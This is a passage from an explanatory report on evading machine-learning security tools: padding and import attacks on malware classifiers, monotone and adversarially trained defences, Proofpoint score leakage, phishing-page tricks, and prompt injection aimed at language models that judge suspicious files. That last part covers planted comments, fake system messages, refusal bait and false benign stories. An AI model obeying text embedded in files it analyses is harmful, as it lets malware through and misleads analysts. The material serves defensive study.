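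It is also unclear how much the fix covered. CERT/CC expected it to stop attacks that used the published text, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits an attacker more. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on the home edition. It had been unable to check the business edition, which the vendor said it had fixed.

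Later that month, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported a test by SE Labs, a company that evaluates security products. SE Labs altered common malware with the original technique and some additional ones, and the updated product caught every variation. The result is good evidence that the update fixed the original flaw, but weaker evidence that the product resists new attacks, because the vendor requested the test and the announcement doesn't give the number of files or describe the additional techniques.

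Ashkenazy doubted that retraining would be simple. He told Vice that the bias towards games was there because the product had been raising false positives on them. Permeh expected a quick repair but agreed that the model might have given such features too much weight. If Ashkenazy was right about the cause, the weakness came from an effort to spare ordinary customers false positives, which is also a reason for setting a high decision threshold.

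### Why padding works

A program file can contain text, data and even code that the program never uses. Windows ignores this material when it runs the program, but a static detector includes it in the features. A malware author can therefore add harmless content with little risk of breaking the program. Unlike the fraudster in the mail-filter example, who had to weaken a message to get it past the filter, the malware author can leave the malicious part unchanged. Removing suspicious features is riskier because the program may need them.

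*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that padding works on linear models and common neural networks because both add up contributions from all the features. Each harmless feature can therefore cancel some of the evidence of malice, until the malicious features still in the file no longer decide the result.

In May 2026, Dautartas and colleagues tested a subtler form of padding that adds imports, the entries that list which Windows functions a program uses. They used 3,799 Windows files, of which 678 were malicious and the rest came from five kinds of ordinary software, such as office programs and security tools. They attacked a detector they had built from several models. They used a neural network to choose which imports to add to each malicious file, with the aim of making it look like the kind of harmless software it already resembled most. The attacker knew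 which features the detector used and had similar training data but didn't know the detector's parameters.

Before the attack, the detector recognised 87.5 percent of the malware. When the attack added 20 imports, detection fell to 30 percent, and with 50 it fell to 5 percent. The choice of imports mattered much more than the number. Adding 20 at random made almost no difference, and adding the 20 imports most common in the chosen kind of software lowered detection only to 69 percent.

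Those figures are for a research model, but Dautartas and colleagues also tested commercial engines. They rebuilt ten malicious files with 50 extra imports each and submitted the original and altered versions to VirusTotal. On average, 48.7 of about 71 engines (about 69 percent) flagged the originals, and 22.3 (about 31 percent) flagged the altered versions.

The researchers attribute the fall to the imports, but part of it may have occurred because rebuilding a file changes its bytes, which can break a signature whatever the new imports are. Skylight Cyber said in 2019 that changing a single byte of Mimikatz was enough to hide it from many products. The comparison included only originals and fully altered files. A third set, rebuilt with random imports, would have separated the two effects. At least 12 engines still flagged every altered file, and the test did not include the behavioural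 monitoring that a full product may add.

### A score that cannot fall

If attackers mostly add things, a defender can use a classifier whose suspicion score never falls when something is added. This is a monotone classifier. If S is the set of features in a program, A is any set of added features and f is the suspicion score, then

f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S).

Suppose a hypothetical detector blocks programs that score above 6. It adds 5 points for encrypting files and 4 for deleting backups, and subtracts 2 each for printing documents and displaying help pages. Ransomware that encrypts files and deletes backups scores 9, so the detector blocks it. If the ransomware's author adds unused code for printing and help pages, the score falls to 5 and the program passes. A monotone version can't subtract points, so it gives 0 for printing and help pages, and the altered ransomware still scores 9 and is blocked.

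A legitimate backup program might encrypt files, delete old backups, print reports and display help pages. The ordinary detector gives it 5 points and lets it run, but the monotone detector gives it 9 and blocks it. No threshold would let the monotone detector allow the backup program and block the ransomware, because both score 9. The ordinary detector can distinguish them only if the ransomware's author hasn't copied the harmless features.

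The maker could instead put the backup program on an allowlist, though it can list only the programs it knows about. An allowlist that checks a file's exact fingerprint is much safer than a model trained to treat the file's features as signs of safety, because an attacker can copy the features but not the fingerprint. Even Cylance's looser list of exceptions looked too hard to imitate, whereas the network's bias was easy to exploit.

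Earlier monotone detectors were considerably less accurate for this reason. In November 2026, Herzog and colleagues presented a design that loses less accuracy. It converts each feature into 200 non-negative numbers, each measuring a different kind of evidence. For each kind, the detector keeps only the largest value among the program's features. It then multiplies the 200 results by non-negative weights and adds them up. An added feature can replace a value only with a larger one, so the score can only stay the same or rise. Keeping only the largest value also prevents a big, harmless program from accumulating a high score from many slightly suspicious features.

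Herzog and colleagues tested detectors with and without a monotone restriction on 224,965 Android apps from Google's app store. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with the correct labels of 400 new apps, mostly ones that the detectors were unsure about. The test covered 30 months from July 2022. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. They tried five attacks, from random additions to a white-box attack that always chose the most effective piece. None of the attacks got a detected app past the monotone detector. The white-box attack succeeded 96.5 percent of the time against the same design without the monotone restriction.

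The table shows how much performance the detectors lose when they are made monotone, measured by the F1 score. In the attacked case, the attacker padded every malicious app, and the detectors could learn from any padded apps among the 400 labelled each month. Padding doesn't affect the monotone versions, so each has one score for both cases.

| Type of detector | Ordinary version, no attack | Ordinary version, attacked | Monotone version |
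|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Tree ensemble | 38.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| Conventional neural network | 37.5 | 17.4 | 13.1 |
| New design | 48.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 |

The monotone restriction lowered the conventional network's score so much that the ordinary version did better even under attack. With the new design, the restriction lowers the score by almost ten points when no malware is padded and raises it by less than two when all of it is. If the ordinary version's score fell in proportion to the share of padded malware, the monotone version would do better only when attackers padded more than about 85 percent of their malware.

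If attackers keep adding code until the detector is so confident in its wrong verdict that it no longer selects the app for labelling, the ordinary version falls to 30.3 and the break-even point is about 55 percent. Few defenders know this share for their own traffic. A monotone detector may therefore be more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement, although the experiment didn't test the two detectors together.

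The guarantee covers only additions, so it doesn't help if an attacker disguises or removes a suspicious feature, or poisons the training data. The results also come from research models on Android. Windows detectors also use features such as header values and byte statistics, which don't simply accumulate as an attacker adds content.

### Training on altered malware

Adversarial training is the main alternative, and its value depends on the attack that supplies the examples. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) used a program that learns by trial and error how to evade detectors. The program chooses which piece of harmless code to add to a malicious app and when to submit the result to the target, which returns only a verdict. It trains on a surrogate model, then applies what it has learned to the real target. The targets were seven Android detectors from research,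 which used three different feature sets, and the apps came from the same collection that Herzog and colleagues used.

The program got 78.8 percent of the malware past the target within 20 queries per app, averaged over all combinations of surrogate and target. When the two shared a design and feature set, it succeeded 96.6 percent of the time and needed fewer than four queries on average. An attacker can test files against an antivirus product unnoticed on a private computer, whereas a bank might notice 20 failed attempts.

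When the researchers used finished examples in an ordinary transfer attack, only 43.3 percent passed, so the learned method of choosing additions transferred much better than the examples did. But a version of the program that chose its additions at random still succeeded 59.4 percent of the time, so much of the success came from these detectors' weakness against padding of any kind. By contrast, the random imports in the May study had almost no effect, perhaps because a piece of code from a real app brings several related features with it.

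McFadden and colleagues then used a white-box version of the program to harden the detectors. In each of 15 rounds, the program learned to attack the current detector, and the researchers added its successful examples to the training data. After this hardening, the program succeeded 9.9 percent of the time and a different white-box attack succeeded 16.3 percent of the time. The program succeeded 62.4 percent of the time against detectors hardened with the other attack's examples instead. That attack always picks the strongest addition, so the detectors train on less varied examples. Hardening with the program's examples lowered the detectors' average F1 score in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8.

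This protection was much weaker against an attacker with new pieces of code. In another experiment, the researchers hardened the detectors with only half of the pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7 percent of the time, but one with the full collection succeeded 91.3 percent of the time. Kantchelian's hardened trees and the hardened version of Magika were also vulnerable to changes they had not been trained on. A monotone detector avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to any added code, including code its maker has never seen.

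Routine updates can also undo the hardening. Malware and ordinary software change over time (called drift), so detectors lose accuracy unless they are updated. Over three years, detectors that were never updated had an average F1 score of 26.7, and monthly updates raised this to 49.8. But the same updates to hardened detectors raised the success rate of white-box attacks from 0.1 to 19.4 percent. Adding fresh attack examples to each update lowered the rate to 0.6 percent, with an F1 score of 49.0. The attacker in this test had stopped learning before the updates began, so one who kept adapting would probably succeed more often.

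### What the other layers catch

It is hard to measure from outside how much the rest of an antivirus product can make up for a fooled classifier. Ponte and colleagues therefore built their own detector with the usual layers and published the results in September 2026. The detector had 236 signatures and an allowlist, a tree ensemble that examined the file, and a neural network that examined the file's behaviour in an emulator (software that imitates Windows). They padded 700 malicious programs and gave the attacker different amounts of knowledge about the first two layers.

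In the most thorough configuration, signatures stopped about 75 percent of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, and about 25 percent when the attacker did. Padding rarely removes a byte pattern that is already in the file, so a blocklist behaves much like a monotone classifier. The padding came from harmless programs and sometimes matched a signature itself, but an attacker who knew the signatures could choose padding that didn't. Signatures aren't hard to obtain, because many products store them on the customer's computer.

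The behavioural layer was of limited help. The most thorough configuration ran every program in the emulator unless an earlier layer had already blocked it, and took more than four seconds per file on average. Faster configurations skipped the emulator whenever the tree ensemble rated a file as harmless with high confidence. This saved most of the time, but an attack that produced such a rating never reached the behavioural layer. In the fastest configuration, the makers had also trained the behavioural network on only the few thousand files that were difficult for the earlier layers, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

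Ponte and colleagues found that the fastest configuration still caught about 96 percent of ordinary malware and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of harmless files. A buyer who looked only at those figures would not notice how much protection against deliberate evasion it had lost. The attacks in the study left the programs' behaviour unchanged, so the results don't show how well the behavioural layer would detect malware designed to evade that layer too.

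## Language models that judge suspicious files

Some security teams now use a language model alongside other tools to examine suspicious files. The model reads text taken from the file and writes, in ordinary language, a verdict or a summary of what the file probably does. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) names two commercial examples: VirusTotal's Code Insight, launched in 2023, and the file analysis in Microsoft's Defender. Analysts who receive more alerts than they can investigate use these answers for triage, which means deciding which files to look at first.

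A compiled program is usually too large for a model to read whole, so other software extracts the informative parts, such as readable text, imported functions, dates and version numbers, and passes them to the model. The model can read a script directly because it is already text. Some analysts also let the model operate their analysis tools, sometimes with permission to run commands, as Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes.

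A language model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents in one stream of text and infers its task from that text, so it may follow a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction. Placing such text in material that a model will read is called prompt injection. The attacker needs only a few sentences, without a gradient or a surrogate model. The game text that misled Cylance's classifier, by contrast, changed the numbers the classifier received but could not change what it calculated. The security company ESET attributes language models' weakness to their current design, which does not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content.

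### FRUITSHELL and its imitators

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, has tracked this technique in 84 samples from four malware families, collected from January 2025 to July 2026 (Fetterman, 2026, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*). The earliest family in the study is FRUITSHELL, a simple script that lets an attacker run commands remotely on the victim's computer. A two-line comment at the top tells AI tools that they need not analyse the script and falsely describes it as a harmless arithmetic exercise. Computers skip comments when they run a script, so the comment can affect only a program or person that reads the file.

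In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found an identical comment in nine other scripts by at least four actors. The actors had taken only the comment, not the rest of FRUITSHELL, and at least one put it into a much more advanced collection of scripts. Talos traced one such text, probably this one, to an instructor who teaches authorised attacks on companies' defences, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026). Google Cloud reports that FRUITSHELL is publicly available and that attackers have used it, but that doesn't show that the comment ever misled a model.

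### Orders, refusals and sheer volume

In June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands uploaded a half-finished program called Skynet to VirusTotal. It contained a prompt injection, text meant to make a language model drop its instructions, take on another task and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tested the program on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. One test system also reported the injection attempt, according to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*.

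Other attackers try to stop the analysis altogether. In 2026 ESET found a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, and the group apparently hoped that a model would refuse the whole file before it reached the malicious code. Malicious packages on PyPI, the public library of Python software, combined similar content with fake system instructions, according to the security firm Socket, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026). SC Media reports that the first wave consisted of 37 malicious files that stole developers' access keys and other credentials. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes Mac spyware that it links to North Korea. The spyware contains 38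 fake system messages meant to make an AI tool abort or refuse its work.

A third approach is to bury the malicious code in filler text. One JavaScript package repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Phishers similarly hide long harmless texts in their emails, according to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*.

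All these attackers evidently expect language models to read their files. Testing whether the texts work requires comparing a model's verdicts on the same files with and without the texts.

### How often it works

In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 percent of runs. Two other teams found that the success rate depends heavily on the model and its input.

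Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its network and uses automated checks to find abusive ones. In March 2026 it found scripts for setting up proxy connections that contained thousands of lines of notices to AI in several languages. For *Adversarial deception* (2026), Cloudflare's researchers inserted similar notices into 100 scripts they already knew to be malicious or abusive, then submitted the scripts to seven models in 18,400 calls. The paper divides the models into flagship and cheaper ones but does not name them.

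Without any notices, the models detected 67.3 percent of the scripts on average. Detection fell to 53.3 percent when the notices made up less than 1 percent of the file, and rose to 99 percent when they made up more than a quarter. One of the cheaper models was easier to mislead, with as few as 20 notices lowering its detection rate from 90 to 67 percent. Cloudflare concludes that a few notices can make a model more likely to judge a script harmless, whereas a large number makes the script easier to detect.

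File size may explain part of that contrast. Twenty notices make up a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, and the models were much worse at judging large files. They detected nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18 percent of those over 3 megabytes, with or without notices. The large files had a few malicious lines among thousands of lines of harmless library code. Here again, padding helped malicious scripts avoid detection, and it did so far better than any message to the model.

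Choi and colleagues added a passage to each malicious program that falsely describes the program as part of a security product and its suspicious abilities as normal for such a product. The passage gives the model no orders. Real security software does monitor other programs and collect data, so the explanation fits the rest of the file. The researchers' own analyser sent each file to a model once. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 35 of 50 unaltered Windows programs as malicious. With the passage added, it rated 30 of those 35 harmless. With explicit orders instead, it rated none of them harmless.

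| Model | Rated harmless, of 35 altered programs | Rated anything less than malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 |

The last column may overstate how much the false story affected GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, because the researchers selected the 35 programs by Gemini's verdicts. The other two models might have rated some of those programs merely suspicious even without the story. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an older model, which analysts were already using in mid-2025. Newer models may resist better, but comparing three models from three companies can't separate the effect of age from other differences.

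The attack worked much better when the story fitted the program. In a simpler version of the attack, Gemini rated 40 percent of the programs harmless when the text described them as academic samples, 51 percent when it described them as authorised security tests, and 83 percent when it described them as a security product. The researchers also altered 40 Linux programs, many of which resembled malware for taking over household devices. The security-product story was less convincing for these, and Gemini rated 16 of them harmless.

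The two models Check Point tested ignored a crudely written instruction, but a well-tailored false story misled Gemini in 86 percent of cases. The Talos figure therefore can't serve as a general success rate.

### Is the text always detectable?

Fetterman says the technique takes little effort, and the nine copied comments support this, since adding one requires no skill and leaves the malware working as before. Attackers would therefore have reason to add such a comment to every malicious file, even if it worked only occasionally, unless it also made the file easier to catch. Fetterman's claim that it does is therefore more important than the success rate. Fetterman argues that the embedded text is always detectable because it must be plain text.

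A filter placed directly in front of the model can search all the text the model receives. It has to be in that position because some pipelines unpack or decode a file first, and the text may become readable only then. Finding particular words is easier than recognising their purpose. A search for the FRUITSHELL comment would catch all ten scripts that contain it. But the false stories in Choi and colleagues' experiment need not mention AI or give an order, and similar sentences could appear in genuine security software, so a rule broad enough to catch them would produce false positives. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes treated the story itself as suspicious, on the grounds that real products rarely contain passages that justify the product to analysts. Gemini mostly accepted the same text.

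Talos's collection of 84 samples is weak evidence on this point because of how Talos assembled it. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a search tool with up to 24 filters, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI systems. Malware whose text is less recognisably addressed to an AI system is therefore less likely to be in the collection.

Text that a defender could detect can go unnoticed for weeks. *macOS.Gaslight* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the Gaslight spyware reached VirusTotal on 22 May 2026 with its 38 fake messages in it, and that static antivirus engines still did not flag it when SentinelLABS wrote its report. The text used in this technique is always readable, but it is detectable only if a defender has thought to look for its wording or the model flags it as suspicious.

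### File contents as evidence

Fetterman recommends building the analysis so that text inside a sample counts as evidence, never as an instruction. The simplest way to attempt this is to tell the model. Choi and colleagues added a warning to Gemini's instructions, saying that the attacker controls all text in the file and that the model must verify any claim in it about the program. With the warning, Gemini still rated 15 of the 35 malicious programs harmless, down from 29.

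The remaining defenses have to be in the ordinary software around the model. For scripts, Cloudflare recommends removing the comments before the model reads the code. Little is lost, because comments don't affect what a script does, although they can help explain harmless code. It makes sense to search the comments for messages to AI before removing them, since such a message is a sign that the file may be malicious. Compiled programs are harder to clean because their readable text is part of the main evidence, so the pipeline can't simply delete it.

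For compiled programs, Choi and colleagues propose that the extracting software check claims before the model sees them. For example, a Windows program can carry a digital signature that identifies its publisher. The software would verify the signature and label the claimed publisher as confirmed, unconfirmed or contradicted. The model could then weigh a security company's name in the text differently from that company's valid signature. The researchers did not build or test this. It would also leave many harmless programs unconfirmed, because small developers often don't sign their work.

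The system also needs a rule for missing answers. When a script contained more than a thousand notices, some of Cloudflare's flagship models returned garbled text or refused to answer. If the system blocks only files that receive a well-formed "malicious" verdict, a refusal lets the file through, which is apparently what UAC-0099 hoped for. ESET recommends that a lack of output trigger further checks. An attacker who provokes a refusal then gains at most a delay, though many such files could overload the analysts who examine them.

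A model that can run commands needs tighter limits, because an injected instruction could make it run harmful commands as well as change its verdict. Check Point made sure its model had no way to cause damage before showing it the Skynet sample.

### One judge among several

Misleading a language model does more harm if the model can overrule a product's other layers. Suppose that, out of 1,000 malicious files, the other layers catch 900 and the model catches 60 of the remaining 100. If text embedded in the files misleads the model 35 percent of the time, it catches only 39 of those 100. When any layer can block a file by itself, the product's total falls from 960 to 939. If the model's verdict of "harmless" can also cancel the other layers' alarms, the product misses 315 of the 900 files those layers caught, and the total falls to 624.

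ESET therefore advises against letting any single model decide alone that code is safe. Juraj Janosik, who heads the company's AI work, says in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) that some other layers of defense may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

The example assumes that the embedded text has no effect on the other layers, which isn't always true. Windows Defender also missed 10 of the 39 Windows programs it had detected before Choi and colleagues altered them. The added material changed the files enough that Defender's signatures and rules no longer matched, even though Defender doesn't interpret the story. Because the alteration left the programs' imports unchanged, this result strengthens the suspicion that rebuilding the files, rather than adding imports, caused part of the fall in detection in the earlier VirusTotal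 test.

A model that cannot block or release files can still help an attacker by changing the order in which analysts review them. Analysts usually start with the files rated malicious, so a file that the model downgrades to "suspicious" waits longer. If the file is already running on someone's computer, the delay gives the attacker more time.

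## Spam filters and phishing-page detectors

Many fraudulent emails contain only a persuasive message and a link, with no file for a scanner to examine. Spam filters classify the message, and phishing-page detectors check whether the linked website imitates a bank or another company to collect passwords. Researchers have copied a commercial spam filter without access to its internals and used the copy to attack it. Criminals mostly seem to use cruder methods, and some security professionals conclude that attacks on the models themselves are a minor problem.

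### A filter that gave away its scores

In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers of the firm Silent Break Security presented an attack on Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters companies' mail before it reaches their servers. The product wrote spam scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Pearce and Landers collected scored data and trained a surrogate model on it, according to their own summary in the AI Incident Database's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*.

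Outsiders could obtain the scores because mail servers return undeliverable mail. If somebody wrote to a nonexistent address at a company, the filter could pass the message on with the score in its headers. The company's server then sent back a failure notice that included those headers.

According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter scored each word and treated a message as spam if its total was too low, so a high score meant "harmless", as in Cylance's antivirus product. The researchers used the surrogate model to learn what kind of content scored well, then wrote malicious emails that the live system did not detect. This was a transfer attack, like the one on MetaMind's image classifier, but against a product that companies relied on.

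### Why a score reveals more than a verdict

The invented mail filter from the first section shows how an attacker can work out a filter's weights from its scores. It computes 6a + 3b − 2c, where b is how much the wording pressures the reader, and blocks any message above 40. Suppose an attacker who doesn't know the weights sends two messages that differ only in b, which is 6 in one and 5 in the other. If the filter reveals its scores, the attacker sees 46 and 43 and knows that b has a weight of 3. Two more messages, each with one other feature changed, reveal the remaining weights, so the attacker can copy the formula exactly after four scored messages.

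If the filter returns only verdicts, the attacker sees "blocked" both times and learns almost nothing about b. Lowering b to 4 reduces the score to 40, and the message passes. The attacker has one message that works, but still doesn't know the weight of b or whether a small change to the web address would have been enough.

The same holds for a linear filter with any number of features. Each scored message gives the attacker an equation,

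w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = s,

in which the attacker knows the features x and the score s and wants the weights w. With n + 1 suitable messages, the attacker can solve for all the weights. A verdict shows only whether the left-hand side is above or below an unknown threshold. Real filters have thousands of features and need not be linear, so an attacker trains a surrogate model on many scored messages instead of solving equations. But the advantage remains, because even a message far from the threshold gives the surrogate something to learn from.

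### Proofpoint's response

The US vulnerability database published the flaw on 30 March 2020. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019 and describes how an attacker could write emails that get better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails".

In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint disputed how much this would achieve. It said the copied score was an interim result in one of its spam engines, and that the product did not use it directly to block spam. The vast majority of customers also ran a newer engine, which updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy made from one set of scores would soon be out of date and would not fit every mailbox. The company also updated its spam rules every five minutes and used other components to look for malware.

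Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, which is low. The company recorded a small loss of confidentiality and no effect on integrity or availability, so the rating covers the leak of the scores but not any fraudulent mail that the leak might help to deliver. Neither the vulnerability record nor the company's response gives a success rate, so it is hard to tell how often the second engine would have stopped the researchers' emails. No criminal use is on record. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case record from the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS, classes the attack as an exercise.

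To stop the leak, Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on a feature that rejects mail to nonexistent addresses, so that no server behind the filter would send the headers back. Customers could also stop the product from writing the detailed scores into headers. Proofpoint said this would not make the product less effective.

Hiding the scores makes the filter harder to copy but doesn't change which words it counts as signs of harmless mail, and spammers can still guess those words. In 2005, Lowd and Meek described "good word" attacks, in which the spammer adds words typical of harmless mail. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that using game text to evade Cylance's product was a rediscovery of this trick.

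Facebook's spam defence gives an attacker much less to exploit. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe it in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The system first checks whether a program is carrying out the action, then whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and then whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's. Classifiers examine the content of the post only after these checks.

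A blocked spammer usually can't tell which of these layers was responsible. The system may also treat copies of the same post differently, removing one, asking for a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs) at the next, and waiting before it acts on a third. Anyone who used these responses to train a surrogate model of the content classifier would have unreliable labels, and the automation check would probably interrupt the attempt.

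### False reports and hidden text

Mail services also use their customers' reports to train spam filters. Whenever a recipient marks a message as spam or moves one out of the spam folder, the service gains a labelled example. A spammer who controls thousands of accounts can try to poison the filter by sending mail to those accounts and reporting it as legitimate. Falsely reporting somebody else's newsletter as spam would produce false positives. Unlike people who submit malware samples, these spammers control the labels too, which makes poisoning easier.

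Raff and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic for most companies. They recommend that a company cryptographically sign each example and its label so that it can detect any later change. That works for a company whose own staff label the data. But when a spam filter learns from reports, a malicious report's label is already false when the service receives it, and signing it would only preserve the false label. Two of their other suggestions fit this case better: collecting several people's labels for each example, and going back to an earlier version of the data after an attack. Collecting several labels helps only if they don't all come from the same spammer.

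In September 2026 Microsoft (2026) described "ASCII smuggling", a newer trick that affects what the filter reads by using characters that most programs don't display. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has a block of invisible duplicates of the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. An email can therefore contain text that its recipient never sees but that a language model or other software will process.

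A spammer could use such text to add words that the filter associates with legitimate mail, or to hide a prompt injection for an assistant that summarises the mail. Neither would make the visible message less persuasive. But a mail service can easily delete the hidden characters before classification or treat them as a warning sign. This would affect few legitimate senders, because the Unicode block is now largely obsolete.

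### What phishers did to an image classifier

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the logs of a commercial phishing-page detector to find out whether criminals use adversarial examples. The detector runs several image classifiers on a picture of a web page to identify logos, compare the page's appearance with known sites and detect login forms. It combines their results into a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. If the score is inconclusive, a human analyst decides, and the decision becomes a new training example.

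The study covered pages from July 2022 and the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often. That month the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and returned an uncertain result for 9,174. Two of the researchers checked these one by one for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after looking at about 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 were merely unlike anything in the training data, for instance because of a company's new logo.

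The table shows how the phishers had altered the 100 pages. The numbers add up to more than 100 because some pages combined several changes.

| Change | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
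| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Blurring, cropping and stretching a picture requires no mathematics and makes it hard for software to read the company's name in it. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades. People still recognise a slightly blurred logo, so the page can still deceive them. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name and could work only if the victim didn't notice.

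Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove how the phishers arrived at these changes, since only the attacker knows whether a blurred logo was a guess or the result of a calculation. They consider guessing far more likely because it works and takes fewer resources.

According to PromptRiskDB, which also reproduces the ATLAS record of this case, the pages evaded the model that compares visual appearance, but other parts of the product still identified them as phishing. The study is therefore better evidence of which methods attackers try than of whether those methods succeed.

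The selection also favours clumsy attacks. The researchers saw only pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently. A page confidently rated harmless would not have gone to an analyst, and a skilled attacker with a surrogate model would aim for that rating. The study shows convincingly that many phishers use simple tricks, but it can't rule out that a few use better ones.

Some phishers avoid the image classifier by keeping the phishing page from reaching it. *PhishLumos* (2025) examined phishing addresses that Japan's national computer emergency team had collected and checked by hand between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanners often failed to retrieve the phishing content. In 38.8 percent of these cases, the site used redirection or cloaking (showing a scanner something different from what a victim sees). In another 37.6 percent, the page was inaccessible or blocked the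 scanner, although some of those sites may simply have gone offline. The remaining 23.5 percent showed only ambiguous content.

### The cheapest way in

These findings raise a serious objection to Kantchelian's statement. Any classifier may get some inputs wrong, but criminals run a business and choose the cheapest method that works. If blurring a logo is enough, they won't pay for a surrogate model. A defender with a limited budget should then spend it on stopping the common tricks, and the classifier's mathematical weakness matters little in practice.

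Two managers at the security company Sophos made this argument on Twitter in July 2022, in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. Joshua Saxe, its chief AI scientist, explained why adversarial examples were not his team's first priority. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, added that calculating the right alteration takes less effort than building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. He bet that if somebody used most of the published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours. The attacker would then have to rewrite the tool, and machine learning would not help with that.

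Battista Biggio, who has studied these attacks for many years, replied that the alterations are legitimate parts of a program file and that defences should make attacks harder. He also thought people should know that classifiers don't learn what their makers expect.

Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides were talking about different attackers. Berlin's argument concerns someone who sends the same kind of attack to thousands of targets, which reveals a pattern. Many research papers assume an attacker who wants to reach one valuable target unnoticed. Such an attacker produces too few samples for a pattern to emerge and may be willing to pay much more. The logs of a phishing-page detector contain mostly mass attacks.

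A 2021 competition gives an idea of how much effort it takes to evade phishing-page detectors. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to get them past seven detectors by altering the pages' code without changing how they looked. They could submit as many versions as they liked, and each detector returned a probability. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used only 320 queries but submitted their last entry on day 42, the final day. A contestant working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-place team made 9,982 queries, probably with an automated tool that took little effort to run. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure the effort behind an attack, but here it would rank the attacks in almost the reverse order of the effort they took.

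Twelve days of a specialist's time is a lot for an ordinary phisher, who can blur a logo in a minute, but very little for a group that expects to steal millions. The same work would probably take longer against a commercial product, because a real phisher usually lacks the visible scores that guided the contestants. However, the main requirement was labour, which better tools can reduce.

Researchers have often given such costs little attention. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on the subject from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63 percent used images in their experiments, and only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only a fifth included experiments on real systems, and 27 percent didn't mention economics. The attack on Gmail's attachment scanner, in which researchers used gradients against a production system, is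 still unusual.

Four years later, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) take much the same view in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. They write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers, and that nobody has yet used attacks optimised against a model on a large scale. The paper as a whole draws on 23 experts from industry and universities, but for this point it cites the study of phishing pages and a 2024 survey, so it repeats earlier findings and adds no new count.

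The objection is good advice on where to spend money, but it doesn't refute Kantchelian's claim that these systems are potentially vulnerable to altered inputs. He didn't claim that attackers would calculate the alterations. A phishing page that the image classifier no longer recognises because its logo is blurred is an adversarial example by the usual definition, even if the phisher blurred it without any calculation. Simple evasion may be more worrying than calculated evasion, because far more people can carry it out.

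### Managing the risk without a robust model

Raff and colleagues extend the economic argument by asking how many attacks a robust model would have to prevent to make up for the extra mistakes it usually makes on ordinary inputs.

Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and z the accuracy that its robust version loses. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ, and a mistake on an attack costs cₐ. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as anything else. The two models then cost the same when

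cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = (1 − A + z) × [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp].

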